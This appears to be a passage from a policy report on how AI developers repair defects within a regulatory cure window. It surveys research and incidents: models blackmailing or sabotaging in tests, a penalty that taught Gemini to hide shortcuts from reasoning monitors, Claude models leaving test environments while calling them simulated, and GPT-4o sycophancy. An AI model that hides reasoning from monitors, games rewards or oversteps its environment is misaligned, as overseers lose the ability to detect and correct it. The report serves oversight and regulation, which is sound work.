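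Inoculation prompting would be hard to use in a cure window. Anthropic's successful version was part of the training. When the company instead added the instruction to records of earlier training and fine-tuned a model on them, this did not prevent the misbehavior, especially in tasks with tools. A developer with a defective model on the market would probably have to repeat the training in which the fault arose.

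*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a later attempt to get the same benefit by training models on documents written to teach them that reward hacking was compatible with good behavior. The models endorsed this idea even under hostile questioning, but the belief did not protect them from the wider misbehavior, whereas inoculation prompts did. A developer that checked its repair by asking the model about its principles would have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

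### Training on the failed test, or on reasons

The blackmail tests led to the most direct comparison of narrow and broad training. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three kinds of scenario, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned it on different sets of examples. (A token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word.)

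| Training examples | Size | Misbehavior afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Scenarios much like the tests, with good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that also reason about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

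The method in the second row resembles what a developer might do after a notice, which is to write thousands of cases like the reported one, each with the right answer, and train the model on them. Even in scenarios very similar to those examples, this removed only about a third of the misbehavior. Adding the reasons for the good conduct helped much more.

In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave an opinion. Although these examples looked little like the tests, training on them worked as well as training on a set 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. For the agreeable chatbot, a developer might similarly use training material that explains, across many subjects, why a good adviser sometimes disagrees, without including the conversation in the complaint.

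Training on broad subject matter was not enough by itself. Anthropic had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the company's published principles. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Someone who judges a repair by a description of the training data could easily miss such a difference.

Anthropic tested a two-step method on two open models, first teaching them a written specification of how they should behave, then training them on examples of good behavior. Misbehavior fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither step alone reduced it nearly as much.

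Anthropic has also sold models with the narrower repair. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios close to the blackmail tests, and the model's blackmail rate dropped almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic had switched to broader methods. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test may "narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem". Such training also makes the test much less useful for detecting that problem.

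They do think direct training is sensible for some narrow faults, such as weakness to one particular trick. They also concede that their methods might not transfer to other companies' models. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic still found AI agents altering records and hiding changes to code in other simulated settings. These failures may or may not have the same cause as the blackmail, and an attorney general would face the same uncertainty with a suspected variant.

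### A penalty that hid the symptom

Changing a reward gets closer to the cause of a fault than adding a filter does, but it can also make the fault harder to see. In October, Dragan and Popa (2026) disclosed an accident of this kind at Google in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this written reasoning, so the model could score better by not mentioning a shortcut.

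Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If shortcuts also increased by the same 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would still have reported a large improvement.

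The run was small and no part of it went into a product. In a comparable run where the penalty had no visible reasoning to act on, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run.

A developer trying to cure a violation could do the same thing deliberately. If it penalized the chatbot for phrases such as "that's the right decision", the chatbot might drop the phrases but keep helping users carry out their plans. The transcripts would look better, and a lawyer reviewing them for the statement of cure might honestly believe the problem was gone.

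### A few reports turned into many examples

Some research is more encouraging about quick repairs. *Rapid Response* (2024) describes a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The researchers took a few observed attacks, generated many more of the same kinds, and trained a safeguard on them all. It stopped many more attacks, including kinds it had not been trained on, with only a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests. Generating extra attacks helped a great deal when few had been observed.

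A chatbot developer could treat a complaint in the same way. It might use the conversation about medication to generate thousands of others, with different illnesses, ages, moods and ways of asking, and train a filter on them. This seems feasible within 60 days, and it would protect users far better than blocking one phrasing. A company that rents its model could often do this too.

The method will probably work less well against sycophancy in general than against jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an attempt to get something forbidden, which the filter can detect. An answer that praises a bad investment looks like ordinary helpful conversation, so the filter would have to catch it by evaluating the investment. Even if the filter caught many variants, the fix would still be narrow in the strict sense, because the model behind it would be as sycophantic as before.

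### Which changes fit in the window

Developers publish few dates for their repairs, but the fixes for the goblins and the blackmail both took longer than 60 days. Internal reports of overfamiliar language in OpenAI's model surfaced in November 2025, according to The Deep Feed (2026). A 60-day window that opened then would have closed by the end of January, at least six weeks before OpenAI retired the personality. But OpenAI faced no penalty and the goblins harmed nobody, so a developer with more reason to hurry might have been much faster.

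Anthropic's release dates suggest a similar timescale. Claude 4 came out in May 2025, Sonnet 4.5 in September and Opus 4.5 in November, so customers waited about four months for a model with the narrow repair and about six for one with the broader repair. Those months also include the other work on each new model.

The estimates below are rough, and they assume a large developer that controls its own model.

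| Change | Probable time | What is likely to take longest |
|---|---|---|
| Filter or new instruction | Days | Checking which harmless conversations it affects |
| Withdrawing a feature or going back a version | Days | Deciding to lose what users like |
| Fine-tuning, if the developer knows the cause | Weeks | Writing good examples and testing for side effects |
| Changing data or rewards and repeating post-training | One to several months | Finding the cause |
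| Training a new model from the start | Many months | The training itself |

The obstacle to fine-tuning is more likely to be finding the right training data than computing time. Anthropic's 3 million tokens of advice are only about as much text as 25 novels, but the company tried many other sets before arriving at that one. A developer with a new kind of fault would have to do its own search, so fine-tuning within 30 days is realistic mainly for a developer that suspected the cause before the notice came.

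### An immediate block and a later repair

A regulator could divide the cure into two stages. The developer would block the reported behavior within days, by adding a filter or withdrawing the feature, and change the training by a later date. OpenAI's repair was roughly similar, since the instruction in Codex suppressed mentions of goblins in a model that had not received the training change.

A staged cure answers the objection that a short deadline forces developers to make narrow fixes, because they can make a fast repair first and a thorough one later. But it doesn't give them a reason to make the thorough one. In the worked example, blocking first and retraining later cost 9, and the developer did both only when variants were penalized. Few of the software vendors that Qi and colleagues studied had planned a temporary fix followed by a proper one. So the second stage needs its own deadline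 and penalty. Texas law has no second stage, but a developer could perhaps promise in its statement of cure to change the training by a set date, since breaching the statement carries a penalty.

The regulator could also ask for a diagnosis by day 60. In Anthropic's usual process, as Kutasov and colleagues describe it, the company first forms a theory of the root cause and runs experiments to test it. It then looks for a repair that works on a test outside the training data, and applies that repair in a large training run. A developer could report on its theory and experiments within 60 days even if the repair was months away, while a developer that had only installed a filter would have no diagnosis to report.

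The second deadline is harder to set. Three months, as in China's draft rules, would have been too short for either OpenAI or Anthropic at the pace they chose. Setting the deadline at the release of the next model would work poorly, because that model may already be in training with the same defect, as GPT-5.5 was. A fixed date would avoid that problem, with the block staying in place until the repaired model makes it unnecessary.

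Blocking the behavior also stops the complaints that might have kept pressure on the developer to fix the cause. To compensate, the developer could record how often the filter activates. If later training has fixed the cause, the filter should activate much less often in every subject it covers. If the count hardly changes, the repair has failed, and the regulator has to decide whether users can rely on the filter indefinitely or the company should withdraw the feature.

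## What AI incidents show about failures that return after a fix

A developer can test a repair before releasing it, but some failures return only after months of ordinary use. A few companies have repaired AI products publicly enough that outsiders could follow the results. These companies acted because of bad publicity, a safety regulator or their own monitoring, and none was in a cure window, so their cases are better evidence of how long repairs last than of what a cure window adds.

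### A blocked label and a restricted feature

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had labeled pictures of Alciné and a friend as gorillas, and posted the result on Twitter. Google apologized and soon stopped the app from using the label at all. When *Wired* tested the app in January 2018, searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys found nothing, even though the magazine had uploaded pictures of them. In 2023 *The New York Times* found that gorillas were still missing from the app's search results.

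The block stopped the app from repeating the insult. But Google had also promised longer-term work on image recognition, and the block was still in place eight years later, which suggests that Google never trusted the results enough to remove it. Users lost little because few people need to search for gorillas, but they would lose much more if a chatbot had to avoid every conversation about medication.

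Blocking is harder when a product offers several ways to do the same thing. In early January 2026, people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real people, including some children, into sexualized images. On January 9 the social network X limited image requests on its platform to paying subscribers, who could still make the sexualized images. Regulators in several countries were by then asking questions. On January 14 X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reporters soon got such images from Grok's separate app, and in tests that Reuters published in February, Grok still complied with most requests.

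### OpenAI's agreeable update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that had much the same defect as the chatbot in the running example. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it had also supported delusions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. Most of the pressure came from user complaints and publicity, and no regulator had set a deadline.

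OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes had together made the model sycophantic. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Together, the changes seemed to have weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. A few expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company released it because the other tests looked good and trial users liked it.

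The rollback removed the update, but OpenAI had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to training as well as to prompts. The company also said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch.

OpenAI made a deeper fix in GPT-5, released in August, a little over three months after the rollback. It scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. In OpenAI's own test, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, a fall of 64%. A 60-day cure period would have ended between the rollback and GPT-5's release, so a statement of cure could have described the rollback but only promised the retraining. Some customers preferred the old model, and after they complained, OpenAI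 restored GPT-4o for paying users and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has a more detailed record because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes recall filings. In every American state, drivers going either way on an undivided road generally have to stay stopped while a school bus's red lights are flashing. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars were stopping for buses and then driving past them.

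Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why its cars could stop for a school bus and then drive on. It had designed the cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. Software from August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software could classify a stopped car as blocking the school bus and move the car out of the way.

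| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | Waymo's monitoring records the first case it later ties to this defect |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation after video of a case in Atlanta |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to release an urgent software fix |
| November 5 to 17 | All 3,067 affected cars receive the fix |
| November 20 | Austin's school district has counted 19 violations |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering the fix it has already made |
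| January 12, 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin |
| November 6 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo faced pressure from its own monitoring, the federal investigation and the school district. Austin ISD complained in its letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five of the 19 violations occurred after Waymo wrote on November 5 that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved in those five may not have had the fix yet. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school travel hours. Waymo refused, saying it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

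School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January. Excluding about three weeks of holidays, the five new violations come to roughly one per school week, compared with the 1.5 a week the district calculated in November. With so few cases, the drop could be due to chance.

The federal count needs similar care. Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). But the defective software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix, while about 50 weeks passed between the fix and the new inquiry, or perhaps 35 without school holidays. Suppose the fix had prevented 70% of violations. The later period would still have produced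 as many as

35 × 0.3 = 10.5

weeks at the old rate, more than the nine weeks before. Waymo was also adding cars. The violations clearly continued, but the fix may have prevented many others. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

The violation on January 12 happened differently. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent a query to a human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

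The same failure had a different cause, so this was not a variant. The fix may have fully removed the defect that Waymo described in its recall report. But if the underlying cause was that nothing reliably kept a car still while a bus had its stop arm out, the fix was narrow, because it prevented only one way the failure could happen.

A cure period would probably have ended before the failure returned. If NHTSA's investigation had started a 60-day period on October 17, that period would have ended on December 16, when every car had the fix and Waymo had filed its recall. The January violation came 27 days later.

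### Two freeway pauses

Waymo's cars also kept driving into freeway construction zones, this time after a wider repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) first describes six cases in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

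Waymo paused freeway service again to look for the root causes. It concluded that the cars sometimes failed to recognize construction zones and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. On June 16 it began installing software that addressed both problems and made cars slow down if they might be in a construction zone. It also gave its remote assistants more ability to help. Waymo began resuming freeway service on June 25.

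The failure returned 133 days later. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone in the Bay Area, and the next day another tried to get around police vehicles holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the DMV noted that the pattern had continued despite the earlier restriction and repairs. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

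Until the ban, Waymo's own safety committee decided when to stop and restart. Now the company has to show the DMV that it has "taken effective corrective actions" (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026), and the ban has no end date. Waymo therefore has a strong reason to find the cause and no reason to release a partial fix to meet a deadline. It issued another recall that month, after its robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and had no final fix by November 28 (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026).

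Waymo's response to a flooding incident in April was closer to a staged cure. One of its empty cars drove into deep water on a 40 mph road. The same day, the company barred its cars from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent repair when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) in May.

### A repair that seems to have held

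Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. By the end of 2024, the company had updated its whole fleet to handle these kinds of barriers better. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and closed it in July 2025, after Waymo's recalls. The company's later recalls over buses, floods, construction zones and police hand signals were for other failures.

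This looks like a broad fix that lasted, though closing a case doesn't prove that no car has hit a gate since. It helped that sixteen collisions gave Waymo's engineers a range of examples. The repair was also easy to test because gates stay where they are, while a construction zone can look different every night.

| Failure | First fix | What happened next | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos label | Block the label | No known repeat, but the block remained | Publicity |
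| Grok's image editing | Limit it to subscribers | Continued, even after a wider block | Publicity and regulators |
| GPT-4o's flattery | New instructions, then rollback | A milder tendency remained until the next model | Publicity |
| Waymo and barriers | New software for the whole class | No known return | Federal investigation |
| Waymo and school buses | New software for one cause | Continued within weeks | Own monitoring, federal investigation and a school district |
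| Waymo and construction zones | Better information about closures | Returned within a month, and again after a software fix | Own review, then a state ban |

Publicity led to the fastest first fix, which OpenAI made within days. The regulators were slower but came back to check. NHTSA opened a second inquiry about the buses, and California made freeway access depend on proof of a repair. These cases show why a regulator might want to look again several months after accepting a cure, though six well-known cases can't establish a general rule.

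### What a published analysis of causes contains

Waymo explained the bus defect in two paragraphs. Anthropic published a much longer analysis after its Claude models got into outside organizations' systems during security tests. The company running the tests had mistakenly left an internet connection open, although the models had been told in their instructions there was none.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed three incidents on July 30, 2026. At the time, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that their surroundings were simulated. On that view, closing the connection would have fixed most of the problem.

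In September Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It had since rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence, questioned the models and examined their internal activity. It now concluded that the models themselves had two faults. They tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and they pursued the task recklessly.

The table combines that assessment with the corrections in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August.

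| Level | What Anthropic found | What it changed or began changing |
|---|---|---|
| Test setup | An open connection and no stated limits on targets | Partners must check isolation, set limits and confirm that the task can be solved |
| Monitoring | Mostly checks of samples afterwards | Monitors that stop a run when a model tries to leave the test environment |
| Model behavior | Biased reasoning and recklessness | More training that rewards stopping when a task can't be done properly |
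| Training | Some tasks that models could cheat on or not solve honestly | Repairing or removing those tasks |
| Release testing | No test with mixed signs of simulation and reality | New tests based on the incidents |

These levels resemble the chain of whys for the chatbot, and Anthropic made changes at each one. But Anthropic did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. Mild forms of it appeared in about 2% to 4% of training episodes and did not become more common over time, so the training did not seem to reward them directly.

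Anthropic found a likely contributor in the training of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. It had trained one version with exercises about respecting limits and one without, and released the one without because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake. To test their effect, it resumed training from a midpoint with a larger set of such exercises. The resulting model averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

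A company facing penalties might hesitate to publish that, because it amounts to saying the company knew of a safer version and chose the one people liked better. An attorney general could use it to argue that a violation was knowing. Anthropic published it without any promise of leniency, though it was also under heavy public scrutiny.

The repairs reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In a simulation of similar conditions, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic cautions that the simulation was built to provoke such behavior, and that the newer models acted this way only after correctly stating that the setting was fake. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the most serious incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as unreal.

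The full analysis took about six weeks from the first disclosure, so a diagnosis within 60 days seems feasible for a large developer with complete records. A developer that had to explain the cause immediately might have sent the July version. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to the records and to employees for its own investigation, so that the company is not the only judge of its explanation.

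### What companies must report

Anthropic chose to publish its analysis. Several new rules require incident reports, but they differ in how much a company must explain.

| Rule | First report due | Causes | Corrections | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest disruptions | The company must investigate | Required | National authority |
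| EU code of practice, most advanced general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Root-cause analysis | What the company has done or plans to do | EU AI Office and sometimes national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not required | Not required | State Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases |
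| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 72 hours | Not required | Not required | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| US vehicle recalls | 5 working days after the company finds a defect | Requested on the form | The remedy | The public |

The European code has the most demanding requirements. A company that signs it must describe the chain of events, the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed. It must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, so it can report quickly and explain later. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must also inform the authorities before altering it in ways that could affect the search for causes. This guards against a hurried repair that destroys the evidence.

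California requires an incident report to include only the date, a short plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. It also defines qualifying incidents narrowly, mostly by death, injury or catastrophic risk. Anthropic's incidents probably would not have counted, since they injured nobody and the models did not try to hide what they did. The chatbot's advice about medication would be unlikely to count either, even if the user came to harm.

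So far the public can learn little from these AI rules. California's first annual summary, which will be anonymized, isn't due until January 2027, and New York's duties begin that same month. The European rules don't require the authorities to publish the reports.

Recall filings are public, but they don't always explain what caused a defect. Waymo left the "Description of the cause" field on NHTSA's form blank in its reports on buses, floods and construction zones. It explained the bus defect elsewhere on the form. For the flood defect, it wrote only that a car might slow down without stopping, which describes the failure but not its cause.

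### Why lists of incidents mislead

Public databases could in principle show how often AI failures return. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects mostly news reports and groups them by incident. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news articles automatically. Reporters often mention the fix a company has promised, but they seldom return months later to test it.

The AI Incident Database has a category for variants, which it defines as incidents that involve the same system as a known incident, with the same causes and similar harms. Under that definition, the chatbot's advice about savings would not be a variant of its advice about medication, because the harm is different. An editor working from news stories would also rarely know whether two failures had the same cause. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often AI incidents recur after a fix.

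Even a careful count of the cases in these databases would be misleading. Suppose companies make 1,000 repairs and 100 fail. Journalists cover 40 of the failures, because broken promises are newsworthy, but only 20 of the 900 repairs that worked. A researcher who collected these 60 stories would find that two thirds of the repairs had failed, when the true figure was 10%, and would miss 60 of the 100 failures.

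Even organizations with good data can easily miss recurrences that draw little attention. When NHTSA began looking into the buses, it thought earlier cases were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. In its first search, Anthropic overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company found the incident in August while gathering records for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

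Publicity also affects how many cases people find. Buses in Austin's school district carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm. Once officials there knew about the problem, they had a reason to check the footage for Waymo's cars, so part of any rise in a count may come from closer attention. But a chatbot conversation usually has no outside witness, so if the bad advice came back in different wording after a cure, the developer might have the only record.

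## How a regulator could tell a narrow fix from a broad one

A regulator can reward broad fixes only if it can recognize them. Critics of cure periods want the law to penalize variants of the reported violation, but someone has to find those variants. Supporters count how many violations companies cure, but the count means little if it treats blocking a phrasing the same as retraining a model. Even a statute that required companies to remove the underlying cause would need a test that a company would fail if it had only blocked the reported phrasing.

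Paperwork is also a poor way to tell a narrow fix from a broad one. The documents that come with a Texas statement of cure describe what the developer did, so someone still has to find out how the model behaves now.

### Testing with unseen variants

The most direct method is to test the repaired model on variants of the reported case that the developer has never seen. The tester first writes down a suspected cause that predicts other failures. For the chatbot, the suspected cause might be that "the model approves of harmful plans when the user wants approval", which predicts bad advice about savings as well as medication. If the developer has sent a diagnosis, the tester can start from that.

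The tester, perhaps with help from another AI model, then writes several hundred conversations that should trigger the same defect. The conversations should differ in subject, wording and how openly the user asks for agreement. The tester keeps them from the developer, which could otherwise train the model on those conversations without fixing the defect.

Next, the tester runs the same conversations on the old model and the repaired one. The old model's results show whether the conversations trigger the defect. If the old model failed only 2 of 300, it would have about a 13% chance of failing none in a second run, even without a repair. The tester should also count broken tests separately. *P2Patch* classifies every attack on a patched program as successful, blocked or inconclusive, so that a program that fails to start isn't counted as repaired. A test in which a chatbot returns an error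 message should likewise count as inconclusive.

The last step is to check ordinary use, since a chatbot that refused to discuss health at all would pass every medication case. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from the programming language PHP. A function that builds a range of numbers crashed when one of its two endpoints was an empty list. One patch corrected how the function classified its inputs, and another made it reject a number paired with text. Both stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests. But PHP lets programmers write one endpoint as text, such as '0', so the second patch would have broken working programs. Only a test that PHP's developers had added with their own fix revealed the difference.

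### What 300 clean answers show

Suppose the repaired chatbot answers the reported message safely, and all 300 unseen variants too. It may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean answers is

(1 − p)^300

This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A quick way to get the same figure is to divide 3 by the number of cases:

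3 / 300 = 0.01

A test of 300 cases could easily miss a rarer defect. The model that Dubiński and colleagues repaired still failed 0.41% of the time under one instruction, and at that rate it would get through 300 cases without a failure about 29% of the time. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the tester would need 3,000 cases without a failure.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of variant in the sample. If all 300 conversations were about medication, a filter for that topic could pass, and the result would show nothing about conversations on savings. Rewordings of a single conversation are even weaker evidence, because they tend to pass or fail together.

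*P2Patch* describes a software flaw that shows how easily a tester can sample the wrong kind of variant. In 2016 the developers of plexus-utils, a Java library, fixed a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside the folder where a user was unpacking it. Their new check rejected any file whose path didn't begin with the folder's path, which stopped the reported attack and every longer version of it. But if the folder was called "target", an archive could still write to a neighboring folder called "target_EVIL", whose path begins with the same characters. A tester who tried 300 longer versions of the original attack would have missed this gap, which the developers closed more than nine years later.

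Suppose a second developer's chatbot also handles the reported message safely but fails 60 of the 300 variants. Its failure rate is about 20%, with a 95% range of roughly 16% to 25%, so the defect is still there. The pattern of failures can suggest what the developer did. If the tester used 100 cases each on medication, savings and neighbors, and all 60 failures were about savings and neighbors, the developer probably installed a filter for medication topics. Failures spread evenly across the three subjects, at about the old model's rate, would suggest that the developer blocked one phrasing.

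A filter that covered all three subjects could hide an unchanged model. To check, the tester would need the developer's cooperation to run the cases with the filter switched off.

### What stricter checks find in software

Researchers who study automated software repair have measured how often a patch passes the original test but fails a harder one. *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models* (2021) notes that GenProg, an early repair program, was reported to have fixed 55 bugs, but only two of its patches were correct under stricter testing.

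*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two AI agents, OpenAI's Codex and the researchers' own Kumushi, repaired 178 vulnerabilities. The agents produced 349 patches that stopped the reported attack and passed the project's own tests. The researchers then spent 12 hours per vulnerability generating altered versions of the attack, which broke 44 patches. Reviewers experienced in security research examined the other 305 and judged that 57 only suppressed the symptom. Altogether, 101 of the 349, or 29%, failed one of the two stricter checks.

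Other researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks on which companies often compare AI models. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced stronger tests for it, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used tests from the original projects that the benchmark had left out. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four people who maintain the original projects reviewed AI-written patches as they would any other contribution.

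| What the patches had passed | Stricter check | How many failed it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported attack and the project's tests | Altered attacks | 44 of 349 (13%) | Wang and colleagues |
| All of those | Expert review of whether the patch fixed the cause | 57 of 305 (19%) | Wang and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | More of the projects' own tests | 68 of 877 (8%) | *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* |
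| SWE-bench Verified | Stronger tests | 2,184 of 11,041 (20%) | Yu and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | Review by maintainers | About half | METR |

Most of these patches came from models that are now at least a year old. Newer models may do better, though in the Northwestern tests on 112 security bugs, Le and colleagues found that successive models got better at stopping crashes but improved only slightly at passing the developers' own tests.

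Some of the failures in the table are not narrow fixes. The maintainers rejected some patches for untidy code, which has nothing to do with whether a patch fixes the cause of a bug. Experts also often can't tell whether a patch is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the official fix. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and remained uncertain about 51. A regulator should expect many uncertain cases too, since people disagree more about what counts as good advice than about whether a program works.

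Inspecting repaired code has not been a good substitute for testing it. Qi and colleagues trained seven automated detectors to recognize code that was still vulnerable, then tried them on incomplete patches. Each was right less than half the time, although the study did not include large language models.

### What the report asks for

A report can make a narrow fix harder to defend if it shows that a failure is systematic. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an event at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from Ai2, and submitted 200 reports. The judges wanted evidence that the model systematically failed to perform as documented. Their most common reason for rejecting a report was that it showed only one example of a known kind of failure.

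During the first day, the judges introduced two payments, $50 for an interesting single answer and $500 for proof of a systematic flaw. Participants then sent in so many single jailbreaks that the judges had stopped paying for them by the end of the day. One security engineer, at first annoyed by the judges' demands, learned to show general failures and left with $2,350. The organizers also logged every prompt and answer, so nobody could report ten failures and leave out a thousand successes.

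A report like this gives the regulator a failure rate to compare with the rate after the repair, but it doesn't guarantee a good repair. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, and the judges had a line added to the documentation saying that the model was not for legal advice. The event was meant to correct the documentation, so this was a proper response, but the model didn't change. Several of the privacy cures in California and Connecticut were of this kind.

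The relative who complained about the chatbot has one conversation and can't run hundreds more, so the attorney general's office, or a tester it hires, would have to run them before sending the notice. The office could then give the developer half of the failed cases to help it diagnose the problem, and keep the other half to test the fix.

Complaints often lack basic facts. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most forms had no dedicated field for details of the system other than the model's name, although developers also need to know the version and whether the user reached it through a website or another company's product. The survey also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, whose models may have the same flaw.

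Longpre and colleagues' new form builds on proposals that Longpre and others made in 2025 for general-purpose AI. People can use it to report any kind of flaw, whether or not the flaw has caused harm or involves an attacker, and can send one report to many developers and public bodies at once. Sending a report to many developers would be useful for sycophancy, because several companies may have trained their models on users' approval.

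Current AI bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws, mostly pay for security vulnerabilities, so they are unlikely to produce much evidence about a chatbot like this one. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google's program defines four kinds of prompt attack, accepts three of them, and sends complaints about harmful content to other channels. The person in the running example wasn't attacking anything, so whoever reported the medication advice would probably earn nothing. A bounty with the DEF CON prices would pay for that report, and ten times as much for proof that the chatbot agrees too readily in general.

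### Checking how the developer made the repair

A regulator can also examine the developer's process, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medical devices under its rules on corrective and preventive action. Until early 2026, those rules required a manufacturer to investigate the cause of a quality problem and identify what would correct it and prevent it from recurring. The manufacturer then had to verify that the action was "effective and does not adversely affect the finished device", as FDA training slides quote the rule. A variant test checks the same two things: whether the defect is gone and whether ordinary use still works. According to MedDeviceGuide's *21 CFR 820* (2026), a new regulation replaced this version on February 2, 2026. The new regulation relies on ISO 13485, an international standard with similar requirements.

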